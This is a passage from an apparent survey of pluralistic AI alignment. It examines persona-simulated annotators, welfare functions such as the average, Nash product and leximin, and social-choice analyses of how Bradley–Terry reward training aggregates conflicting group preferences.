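Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also told one model that the two ends of the political scale meant extreme left and extreme right. In Chile, the simulated divisions between left and right had run opposite to the real ones (a correlation of −0.44), but with this change they ran in the same direction (0.41). The match with individual people rose by only about 4 points, however, and the simulated population became even less varied, so a simulation can reproduce a familiar political divide while mispredicting most individuals.

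When the simulated members of a group vary too little in their preferences, they exaggerate gaps in win rates. If 60% of one real group and 40% of another prefer a policy's answer, the gap is 20 points. If every simulated member instead sides with their group's majority, the win rates become 100% and 0%, and the gap grows to 100 points.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) measured such exaggeration in 23 open-weight models that rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Black annotators rated texts 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. An audit based on these models would have found a gender difference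 that hardly exists among the human annotators.

Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile made the instruction-tuned models match women and Black and Asian annotators less well on average, mostly because of the offensiveness task. It did not worsen the match for any of these groups on the politeness task. The same profiles helped models without instruction tuning match every group better. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from a profile than smaller ones. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from profiles on American survey data, and accuracy sometimes fell noticeably in small subgroups.

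The best evidence for simulating groups with models comes from *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, instead of asking them to act as a member. For women, one estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgements.

Estimating a group's views more accurately than five of its members is a lower bar for a model than it sounds. Suppose 30% of a group find a comment toxic. Estimating that percentage from one member's yes-or-no answer gives an average squared error of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, and averaging five members' answers reduces the error to 0.042. A model whose estimate was always wrong by 20 points would have a slightly lower error, 0.04, but would be useless for detecting a 10-point gap between groups. Collecting more human answers reduces their error, while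 repeating the model's estimate doesn't remove its bias.

Amin and colleagues found larger errors for narrower groups, and generally for less common ones. People were also better than most models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's judgements of each comment would differ. A fairness audit needs to measure those differences.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures a model's accuracy about a group by how many real group members a survey would need to match it. A useful baseline is to assume that each group answers like the whole population. In recent polls split by party, this baseline was as accurate as asking 11 of each party's supporters. In the American General Social Survey, it was as accurate as asking 36 group members. A simulation could therefore score well while assuming that groups don't differ, which is what an audit is supposed to test. In the polls,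 GPT and Claude models were as accurate as asking 14 to 65 respondents when asked about the group and the population separately, and more accurate when asked about both together. Three small open models did worse than the baseline even when they saw the overall result.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that some prompts improve agreement with individual respondents but make the group's distribution of answers less accurate. The study covered only 340 respondents and two questions, but it supports checking individual agreement and the group distribution separately. It also recommends validating a prompt on different people from those used to choose it.

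### Tired annotators

Real people pose a different problem, because their judgements may depend on how they feel that day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained strain could make annotators favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper has no direct evidence that this happens in preference annotation. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material.

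If strain raises the chance of choosing a comforting answer by $\delta$, and a share $f$ of a group's judgements come from strained annotators, the group's overall rate of choosing comforting answers rises by $f\delta$. Suppose $\delta$ is 15 points, and strain affects 40% of one group's judgements but only 10% of another's. The first group will choose comforting answers 4.5 points more often, even if the two groups have identical preferences when rested. A reward model that matches those rested preferences could then agree with the two groups at different rates.

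Adding annotators would not remove a difference caused by working conditions if the new annotators worked under the same conditions. Shared conditions can also make annotators' judgements less independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide only about as much information as 48 independent people. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation for preference annotators.

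Researchers can look for these effects by checking whether a person's choices change during a session, or whether many people's choices change together after new instructions. They need to account for changes in the prompts, because distressing topics may themselves call for different answers. A better design would give every group the same mix of prompts in random order, with similar hours and breaks. Repeating some questions on another day would show whether a difference between groups lasts.

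### What an audit should report

At a minimum, readers need enough information to tell a difference in service from chance, disagreement within groups or a faulty stand-in:

- The number of people, prompts and pairs in each group, along with how the researchers recruited people, whom they excluded and when they collected the judgements.
- Every group's result, including the small groups, with an interval that treats people as the units. If the conclusions extend to new prompts, the interval should account for the choice of prompts too.
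- The largest gap next to the gap that shuffled group labels produce, and the number of comparisons the researchers made.
- Each group's agreement ceiling and shortfall, or a statement that the data can't support an estimate.
- For simulated annotators, the exact model and prompt, the effect of swapping the answers' order, and a comparison with real members of each group on the same task. That comparison should use people whose answers played no part in choosing the prompt, and it should test whether the simulation predicts differences between groups better than assuming there are none.

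## What is a fair compromise when groups want opposite things?

Even if an audit measured exactly how satisfied each group would be under every policy a developer could release, researchers would still need a way to choose between a policy that suits one group and one that suits another. A welfare function does this by combining the outcomes of all groups into one number, such as their average or their minimum.

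Let $u_g$ be group $g$'s satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w_g$ its share of the population. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists the usual welfare functions. With each group weighted by its size, the average and the Nash product are

$$W_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g w_g u_g, \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \prod_g u_g^{\,w_g}$$

and the minimum is $\min_g u_g$. Leximin is a refinement of the minimum. If two policies are equally good for their worst-off groups, it compares the next-worst-off groups, and so on.

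Here are four policies for a population that is 80% group A and 20% group B:

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Average | Nash product | Minimum | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.90 | 0.10 | **0.74** | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 | **0.65** | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** | **0** |
| S | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0** |

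P has the highest average, Q has the highest Nash product, and R ranks first under both the minimum and leximin. The choice also depends on how the groups are weighted. If both groups counted equally whatever their size, Q would have the highest average, at 0.60 against 0.50 for P.

### The case for the average

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi (1977) asks which of two societies you would choose if you had an equal chance of ending up in any position in the one you chose. A rational person would choose the society with the higher expected utility, which in this case is the average utility of everyone in it. Someone with an equal chance of being any user has an 80% chance of being in group A, so their expected utility is 0.74 under policy P and only 0.66 under Q.

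Many people would still prefer Q, because P carries a one-in-five risk of 0.1. Harsanyi answers that utility already includes people's attitudes to risk. He infers utility from the gambles people accept. For example, someone who pays \$5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of \$1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about winning as about losing the \$5. If you would rather have 0.5 for certain than an even chance of 0.9 or 0.1, the step from 0.1 to 0.5 is worth more to you than the step from 0.5 to 0.9, and the scale is wrong to make the two steps equal. This is a good answer, but the argument then applies only to utilities that include attitudes to risk. Bradley–Terry rewards measure how consistently people choose between answers, and nobody has asked the annotators what risks they would take to get one answer rather than another.

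Harsanyi also gives an argument that doesn't use the thought experiment. He assumes that each person and the moral judge have consistent preferences under risk, and that the judge prefers one option to another whenever somebody does and nobody prefers the reverse. The judge must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, and treating everyone alike makes the weights equal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses this theorem to justify training language models on the sum of users' rewards.

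The same justification doesn't apply to ordinary RLHF. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how average welfare changes when developers give one source of training data slightly more weight. Once ordinary training settles, these effects cancel out across the sources, but average welfare might still rise if some sources had more weight and others less. With the best possible weights, each effect would be zero.

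The main moral objection is that the average does not reflect who gets what. In *Equality of What?*, Amartya Sen (1979) imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone who is very easily pleased. Maximising total utility would give the disabled person less income, even though they already get less utility from the same income. A group that is hard for a language model to serve could be disadvantaged in the same way, since effort spent on an easier group would raise the average faster.

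### The case for the worst-off

John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to reach a very different conclusion. In his "original position", people choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be, and Rawls argued that they would give priority to the worst-off. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that people in this position would have to judge every option by its worst outcome, which leads to absurd decisions. (Nobody who reasoned like this would ever cross a road.)

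In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had already called the rule for fair distribution and the rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and he gave reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. Part of his wider case is that nobody deserves the talents they were born with. Something similar seems true of tastes and values. People in group B didn't choose to live among people who mostly disagree with them, and it seems unfair to give them a worse chatbot for that reason alone.

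But Rawls applied his rule to "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income, not to satisfaction, and he gave basic liberties priority over everything else. Sen explains one advantage of using primary goods, which is that a rule that raises the lowest satisfaction would give extra resources to people who need champagne and caviar to feel as content as others do with a sandwich and beer. Methods that train for the lowest group reward, such as MaxMin-RLHF, have this problem, because a group that dislikes nearly every answer would control the training.

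Sen shows which assumptions lead to leximin. Take four levels of satisfaction, $a > b > c > d$. Someone who cares about equality might hold that giving two people $b$ and $c$ is always at least as good as giving them $a$ and $d$, however large or small the gaps between the levels are. Leximin follows if we also assume that a distribution is better when it is higher at every rank, and that the rule must rank all possible distributions using only the satisfaction levels in them.

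The problem with leximin is that it ignores how large or small each group's gain or loss is. It ranks satisfaction levels of 3 and 2 above levels of 4 and 1, which is reasonable, but it also ranks them above 10 and 1. Similarly, it would choose policy R over one that gave group A 0.99 and group B 0.54.

It also gives the worst-off position priority whether one other person loses out or a million do. Sen reports a proof that rules out a natural compromise, which is to give the worse-off person priority only in conflicts between exactly two people. Given the same background conditions, anyone who accepts the rule for two people must accept it for any number.

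### The Nash product

The Nash product comes from bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash considered two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He proved that only one solution is efficient, treats the two people symmetrically, does not depend on the units of either person's utility, and stays the same when unchosen options are removed. That solution maximises the product of the two people's gains compared with having no agreement.

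Whether a product rises or falls depends on the proportional change in each group's satisfaction. Moving from P to Q lowers group A's satisfaction by 22% and multiplies group B's by five, which raises the product even though group A is four times as large. Moving from Q to R lowers group A's satisfaction by another 21% and raises group B's by only 10%, so the product is highest at Q.

Measuring each group's gains from what it would get without an agreement makes sense as a theory of bargaining, but people who would do badly without one have to accept less, which is a doubtful basis for fairness. If group A would get 0.5 without a shared policy and group B would get 0.05, the Nash product of their gains is highest for P. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, avoid this problem by measuring from an "origin" that is one of the worst states for everybody. They prove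 that the product is then the only rule that meets their criteria for a reasonable welfare function. Someone still has to decide what the worst state is, which for a chatbot could be a refusal, an insult, or no chatbot at all.

### Levelling down

A metric that measures only the gap between groups gives R and S the same perfect score, although both groups get almost twice as much from R. It even ranks S above Q, though both groups prefer Q to S.

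Derek Parfit (1995) calls this the levelling-down objection in *Equality or Priority?*. Most egalitarians also want people to be better off, so they can agree that Q is better than S overall. But if they think inequality is bad in itself, they have to say that S is better than Q in one respect. Parfit's example is blinding everyone who can see without helping anyone who can't, which many people think would not be better in any respect.

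One solution is to give priority to people who are badly off instead of valuing equality. The minimum, leximin and the Nash product all do this to different degrees, and none of them ranks a policy above one that is better for everybody.

Gaps can still matter. Parfit describes egalitarians who object to how an inequality came about rather than to the inequality itself. If group B does worse because the developers threw away its data, its members have a complaint even if they are fairly satisfied. They can ask the developers to serve them better, but they gain nothing if the developers serve group A worse. Inequality can also have bad effects, such as damaging people's self-respect. A gap is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the drawbacks of the FaRM repair showed that it is a poor training target.

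### Comparing satisfaction between people

The table is based on the assumption that 0.5 means the same thing for both groups. Each rule depends on a different part of that assumption, and *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) explains this for the average and the minimum. The last column shows how each choice can change if the scores are wrong.

| Rule | What must be comparable | Example |
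| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Differences in satisfaction | Doubling group B's scores makes P and Q tie |
| Minimum and leximin | Levels of satisfaction | Adding 0.1 to group B's scores changes the choice from R to Q |
| Nash product | Neither, but each group needs a meaningful zero | Measuring from 0.5 and 0.05 changes the choice from Q to P |

Reward models trained on each group's choices provide none of this, and slider ratings provide it only roughly.

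Harsanyi thinks people can make these comparisons anyway, and do so whenever they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. They imagine having each friend's tastes, upbringing and circumstances, and ask how they would then feel. This assumes that people react alike once we allow for their known differences. Nobody can test that assumption directly, but Harsanyi points out that we already rely on it when we believe other people have feelings at all.

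Other economists, most famously Lionel Robbins, have denied that such comparisons are possible. Harsanyi thinks they exaggerate, but he concedes that mistakes are likely when people come from very different cultures, and that he might never know how much others enjoy abstract art that he doesn't enjoy himself. Value conflicts between annotators seem closer to the abstract art example than to the concert ticket. It is very hard to tell whether a religious user minds a secular answer more than a secular user minds a religious one.

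If researchers know only how each group ranks the policies, they can conclude much less. Group A ranks them P, Q, R, S and group B ranks them R, Q, S, P. Both groups prefer Q and R to S, so we can rule out S. The groups rank the other three in exactly opposite orders, and the rankings don't show that Q is a good compromise. If Q gave the groups 0.56 and 0.31 instead of 0.70 and 0.50, neither ranking would change.

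Developers can still count how many people prefer each policy, which favours P. They can also use leximin if someone can judge who is worse off under which policy, for example that group B is worse off under P than group A is under S. Harsanyi notes that a person can consistently accept such comparisons of levels while rejecting comparisons of differences.

### Four aggregation rules tried on survey data

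Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared several rules for combining groups' preferences during training. They used federated learning, in which each group keeps its own data. A central server sends the model's answers to every group, each group's local model scores them, and the server combines the scores into one reward.

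The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, with 2,554 questions on politics, religion and other topics. In one task, a small Gemma model predicted what share of people would choose each option. In the other, it ranked the options from most to least popular. The prompt referred to "a typical group" without naming a country, so a single answer had to suit every country.

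The server combined the countries' rewards by taking their minimum, maximum or average, or by using an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries where the model has scored poorly. Under the published rule, a country whose past score is 0.2 lower than another's gets about seven times the weight.

Srewa and colleagues measured fairness with the index

$$\mathrm{FI} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{q \in X} \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{CoV}(q)^2}$$

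where $X$ is the set of questions and $\mathrm{CoV}(q)$ is the standard deviation of the countries' rewards on question $q$ divided by their mean. An index of 1 means that every country got the same reward.

These are the results for the ranking task when the reward was a "Borda" score, which gives credit for each option in the right place and most credit for the top one:

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst country's score |
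| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | **0.47** |
| Adaptive | **0.95** | **0.61** | 0.45 |

Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule, but in their table the worst-served country scores 0.45 under it, slightly below what plain averaging achieved. They say the rule does best for that country, at 0.61, but 0.61 is the average score in the table.

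Training for the minimum gave the lowest worst-country score of the four rules. When the reward was a rank correlation, training for the maximum did best on all three measures. That would be surprising if the countries' preferences really conflicted, so they probably mostly agreed, and what pleased one country also pleased the others. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that their data may be unusually easy in this respect. They also report a single figure per setting without uncertainty intervals, so differences of 0.02 may be noise.

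In the prediction task, the adaptive rule and the plain average had almost identical results with the two rewards the study recommends. This is expected, because the adaptive rule switches to plain averaging when the index is at least 0.9, and the index was already at least 0.97 with both rewards before reinforcement learning.

Like any gap metric, the index can be perfect even when performance is poor. For the four policies above, it would be 0.61 for P, 0.97 for Q and 1 for both R and S. In the study, models trained to reproduce the whole ranking exactly had an index of 1.00 on that measure, although they succeeded only about 28% of the time.

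The index also assumes that satisfaction has a meaningful zero, that levels are comparable between countries, and that every country counts equally regardless of population. The choice of zero matters a lot for rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. For example, two countries with correlations of 0.3 and −0.1 have an index of 0.2, but converting the same correlations to a scale from 0 to 1 raises the index to 0.97.

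An earlier experiment also found that aiming at the minimum doesn't reliably raise it. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) selected statements for groups of people by the average, the Nash product or the minimum of the members' predicted ratings. When people rated the statements, those selected by the average had a higher minimum rating than those selected by the minimum. A likely reason is that the minimum depends on a single prediction, so one bad error can decide the choice, while errors partly cancel in an average. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) shows that, in theory, the error shrinks at the same rate for all three rules as the data grow, but that is little help in predicting which rule does best with the data a developer has.

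### Sharing influence instead of satisfaction

Another ideal is that each group should have influence in proportion to its size, which avoids comparing people's satisfaction. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that pure reward maximisation does not achieve this. If 50.1% of people want one answer and 49.9% want another, the policy always gives the first, and a tiny shift in opinion would make it always give the second.

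Randomising between answers is one way to share influence. The simplest method, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, picks a person at random and gives their favourite answer. Parfit mentions a related idea, that when a good can't be divided, fairness may require a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance.

Suppose group A always wants answer $a$, group B always wants answer $b$, and the policy gives $a$ with probability $p$. Group A then gets its answer $p$ of the time and group B gets its answer $1-p$ of the time. The average is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$, which is highest when the policy always gives $a$. The minimum is highest at $p = 0.5$. The logarithm of the Nash product is

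$$0.8 \ln p + 0.2 \ln(1-p)$$

which is highest where $0.8/p = 0.2/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.8$. In this simple case, the population-weighted Nash product gives exactly proportional influence.

Lotteries can miss good compromises, though. Tossing a coin between policies P and R would give group A an expected 0.725 and group B 0.325. Policy Q gives them 0.70 and 0.50, so group B gains 0.175 while group A loses only 0.025. Random dictatorship would never select Q, because it uses only people's first choices and Q is nobody's first choice. Random dictatorship also can't be run exactly on ordinary preference pairs, for reasons covered under the formal tests of aggregation methods.

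A lottery is also more attractive over a thousand questions than over one. Someone who asks a single important question gets one answer, and may not be consoled by the fact that other people got a different one. And if a fifth of annotators want the model to insult some minority, proportional influence means it does so a fifth of the time.

### Should every preference count?

Harsanyi, who otherwise wants everyone's preferences to count equally, would leave out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He bases our duties to others on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt someone else. In a passage that Sen quotes, Rawls went further and held that pleasure in other people's deprivation is wrong in itself. Sen thinks we needn't go so far, because if such pleasures count for even slightly less than equally strong pleasures from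 food or leisure, satisfaction scores alone can't determine which policy is best.

Excluding preferences can change which policy is chosen. If answers that demean group B contributed 0.3 of group A's 0.9 under policy P, excluding those answers would cut P's average from 0.74 to 0.50, and Q would have the higher average.

Harsanyi cites the philosopher J. J. C. Smart as holding the opposite view, that satisfaction counts whatever its source. The best practical argument for this view is that somebody would have to decide which preferences to exclude. Harsanyi wrote that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward, so he didn't think anyone had one. In many value conflicts each side regards the other's preferences as harmful, so a developer who excludes "antisocial" preferences may be taking a side. Preference pairs make the decision harder because they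 don't record why an annotator rejected an answer.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others' welfare, whether malicious or kind. This stops people with many well-wishers from counting several times over. It would also exclude an annotator's preference that the model refuse someone else's request for that person's own good.

How strongly people want something can also differ from how urgently they need it. Sen takes this distinction from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who judges well-being by objective standards rather than by people's tastes. In the college-advice chatbot example, the poorer students urgently need to hear about the Pell Grant even if they have no preference about it because they have never heard of it. Harsanyi would reach the same conclusion by counting the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant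 facts and reasoned carefully. Both approaches require someone, usually the developer, to judge what other people need or would want.

None of these calculations count people who never annotate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule instead of society's preferences. Suppose a third group, as large as A and B together, provides no judgements and would get 0.2 from policy P and 0.6 from Q. The average over everyone is then 0.47 for P and 0.63 for Q, but P still scores higher in the developer's data.

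Theories disagree about whether people who are affected by a model but did not help produce it have a claim. Utilitarians count everyone affected. Parfit describes contractarian views under which only those who help produce a good are entitled to share it, which excludes children and future generations. Such a view fits a cooperative whose members build a model for their own use, but it fits commercial chatbots badly, because the annotators are paid and most of the people affected had no chance to contribute.

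## Can an aggregation method be tested without a right answer?

When opposed groups judge the same answers, there is no correct ranking to test a method against. Voting theorists have the same problem with elections, and alignment researchers have borrowed two of their ways to evaluate methods without one. The first is to list properties that any reasonable method should have, called axioms, such as never overruling a unanimous preference, and prove whether a given method has them. The second is to assume that everyone has some level of satisfaction with each answer, and prove how far the average can fall below the best possible when a method uses only people's choices. Both approaches use idealised populations, so they can show which mistakes a method can make, but not how often it makes them.

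### Why pooled training ranks answers like a Borda count

In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. With three candidates, the first gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. A candidate's total is therefore the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters.

Bradley–Terry training on pooled choices produces the same order. Suppose people compare every pair of answers equally often, and let $p(x \succ y)$ be the share who choose $x$ over $y$. At the lowest point of the loss, its slope with respect to every reward is zero, which gives

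$$\sum_{y \ne x} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = \sum_{y \ne x} p(x \succ y)$$

for each answer $x$. The right-hand side is the answer's Borda score, up to a constant factor. The left-hand side is the score the reward model predicts, and it is larger for answers with higher rewards. So if one answer has a higher reward than another, it must also have a higher Borda score.

Suppose 60 people rank three answers $a, b, c$ and 40 people rank them $b, c, a$.

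| Voters | Ranking | Points for $a$ | Points for $b$ | Points for $c$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | $a, b, c$ | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | $b, c, a$ | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Answer $b$ wins, although 60% of people prefer $a$ to $b$. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives $b$ a 58% chance of beating $a$, while the true figure is 40%. The model can't fit all three pairs correctly, and it gives $b$ a higher reward because everyone prefers $b$ to $c$.

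If the developers remove $c$, only one pair is left and $a$ wins. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) stress in *Differential Voting* that Bradley–Terry training always sides with the majority on a single pair, and follows the Borda count only when one set of rewards has to fit many pairs.

In RLHF, the developers decide which answers people compare, whereas candidates in an election put themselves forward. If the developers draw both answers in each pair independently from the same mixture, $b$ gets the highest reward when $c$ makes up more than a fifth of the mixture, and $a$ gets it when $c$ makes up less. Changing the share of $c$ can therefore change which answer the policy learns to give, even though nobody ranks $c$ first.

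### Consensus choice or violation of majority rule?

There is a good case for $b$. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank $a$ last. The order $b, a, c$ also matches two of the three pairwise preferences of everyone in both groups, so the agreement rate is 67% for each group and the agreement disparity is zero. The order $a, b, c$ would match 100% of the larger group's preferences and 33% of the smaller group's. If each step down a ranking lowers people's satisfaction by about the same amount, $b$ also gives higher average satisfaction than $a$.

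The case against $b$ is that 60% of people put $a$ first, so $a$ beats each of the other answers head to head, making it the Condorcet winner. It also seems arbitrary for the presence of $c$ to determine whether $a$ or $b$ wins when nobody has changed their mind about either.

The Borda count is also easy to manipulate. If the 60 people pretended to prefer $c$ to $b$, the totals would be 120 for $a$, 80 for $b$ and 100 for $c$, so $a$ would win.

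The rankings don't show how much either group cares, so we can't tell from them which reading is right. But developers rarely choose between the readings deliberately. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that preference training can amount to a Borda count even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

### Two axioms

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward training against two standard axioms:

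- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers $x$ to $y$, the method must rank $x$ above $y$.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to express that ranking, the method must produce it.

The second axiom is conditional because majority preferences can form a cycle, in which most people prefer $a$ to $b$, most prefer $b$ to $c$, and most prefer $c$ to $a$.

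The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality. If everyone prefers $b$ to $c$, then anyone who prefers $c$ to some other answer also prefers $b$ to it, so $b$ does at least as well as $c$ against every other answer and also beats $c$. But it fails pairwise majority consistency. In the example, the majority's ranking is $a, b, c$, but the Borda count returns $b, a, c$.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) considers it obvious that a final ranking should respect both unanimous and majority preferences. This is hard to dispute for unanimous preferences, but pairwise majority consistency is a doubtful test of fairness between groups. Here it requires the ranking that matches 100% of one group's preferences and 33% of the other's, and a developer could satisfy it by deleting the smaller group's records.

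Pareto optimality protects everyone, but it applies only when preferences are unanimous, which is rare in large groups. Even if each of 100 people independently had a 95% chance of preferring $x$ to $y$, they would all prefer $x$ only 0.6% of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) argue in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If one answer is both more helpful and less harmful than another, it should get the higher reward.

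### How training can overrule everybody

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give every answer any score. In practice, the model computes scores from features of the answers. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, a linear reward $r(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \cdots$, where the $x_i$ are the answer's features and training chooses the weights $\theta_i$. This resembles a language model whose last layer turns a fixed internal description of each answer into a score.

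They prove that Bradley–Terry training can then violate both axioms, even with everyone's complete ranking. The theorem covers a wide class of convex losses, so switching to another common loss does not help. Their proof uses six answers, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that four are enough. Here is an example of that kind, with two features called detail and accuracy:

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy |
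| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | 2 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 |
| $c'$ | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Suppose 80% of people like both features but care four times as much about accuracy, so they rank the answers $a, b, c', c$. The other 20% care only about having less detail and rank them $c', c, b, a$, so everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$.

Fitting a linear Bradley–Terry reward to these rankings gives a weight of about 0.74 to detail and 0.32 to accuracy. Answer $c$ scores 0 and $c'$ scores about −0.006, so the reward model ranks $c$ above $c'$ even though every voter prefers $c'$. It also fails pairwise majority consistency, because a reward with weights of 1 and 4 would have produced the majority's ranking exactly.

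This happens because $c$ and $c'$ are almost identical, so their scores are nearly equal whatever the weights, and the pair has almost no influence on the fit. The weights depend on the comparisons among $a$, $b$ and $c$, where the answers differ a lot. People split 80/20 on whether $a$ beats $b$, and those two answers differ only in detail, so fitting that split requires a substantial weight on detail. Only the comparison between $c$ and $c'$ shows that the majority would happily trade some detail for accuracy, and it barely affects the weights.

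Hollender and Kraiczy describe this as a limited budget. If everyone agreed, training could keep increasing the weights until it ranked every pair correctly. Disagreement penalises large weights, because a large margin adds a large loss whenever someone chooses the other way. With moderate weights, fitting some comparisons better can mean fitting others worse, and training tends to favour common comparisons or those between very different answers.

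The violation in this example is tiny. A reward difference of 0.006 changes the predicted choice probability by less than a fifth of a percentage point, which no user would notice. The theorem shows that reward training doesn't guarantee respect for unanimous preferences, but it doesn't show that trained reward models often violate them by enough to matter.

### Attempts at repair

Ge and colleagues prove that penalising disagreement with the majority's choice in each pair, instead of with individuals' choices, guarantees one of the axioms, pairwise majority consistency, for nearly any sensible loss. But they also prove that with linear rewards, any method that uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. Such a method can't distinguish a preference held by 51% of people from one held by everyone.

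Their own method satisfies both axioms. It gives each answer a Copeland score, the number of other answers it beats by majority. It puts first the highest-scoring answer that some choice of weights could rank first, then fills second place the same way, and so on, never contradicting a unanimous preference. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, it would rank the answers $a, b, c$. However, it solves a series of optimisation problems over a fixed list of answers, which is very different from how developers train reward models.

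An and colleagues try to get the same benefits from ordinary training by changing the loss. If $\Delta$ is the reward difference between two answers and $y$ is 1 or −1 depending on which one the annotator chose, their "soft Copeland" loss is

$$-\,y\,s(\Delta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$$

Here $s$ is an S-shaped curve that flattens at large differences, so a clear win counts about as much as an overwhelming one. The second term stops the rewards from growing without limit.

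The size of $\lambda$ looks like a purely technical setting, but it determines which voting rule the developers use. In the 60/40 example, $a$ ranks first when $\lambda$ is small. A large $\lambda$ keeps the rewards in the nearly straight part of the curve, so the fit becomes a least-squares fit to the margins of victory and $b$ ranks first, as in a Borda count.

The link to Copeland's rule is also weaker than the name suggests. An and colleagues prove that the loss matches the majority's choice on any single pair, but their result about counting wins concerns wins under the model's own rewards, not people's choices. When $\lambda$ is very small and every pair is equally common, minimising the loss means contradicting as few individual choices as possible. This is Kemeny's rule, a different voting rule for which the paper proposes a separate loss. Ge and colleagues found that Kemeny's rule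 also loses Pareto optimality when rewards must be linear.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model gives no general guarantee either. Polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can still violate both axioms, and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters can still violate Pareto optimality. But the counterexamples do get larger. For a polynomial of degree $d$, they use $d(d+1)+2$ answers, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10.

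Restricting the data works better. If the differences between compared answers point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length, linear training recovers Pareto optimality under some further assumptions. The equal lengths ensure that no pair is too similar to affect training. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Real answers never form such an even set, but the result suggests that developers could reduce violations by choosing or reweighting their comparisons.

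### Disagreement that the model cannot see

Sometimes no set of rewards can fit people's choices, however flexible the model. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give the example of three answers arranged in a circle, where people prefer each answer to the next in two thirds of comparisons. To fit one pair, the reward difference must be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The three differences around the circle would then add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero because the circle ends at the answer where it began. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward.

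Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, and the agreement cost comes from choices that no single score can reproduce. A richer description of the answers lowers the embedding loss, but it also lets the model distinguish more answers. This exposes more circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which can raise the agreement cost. In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for a description of intermediate size.

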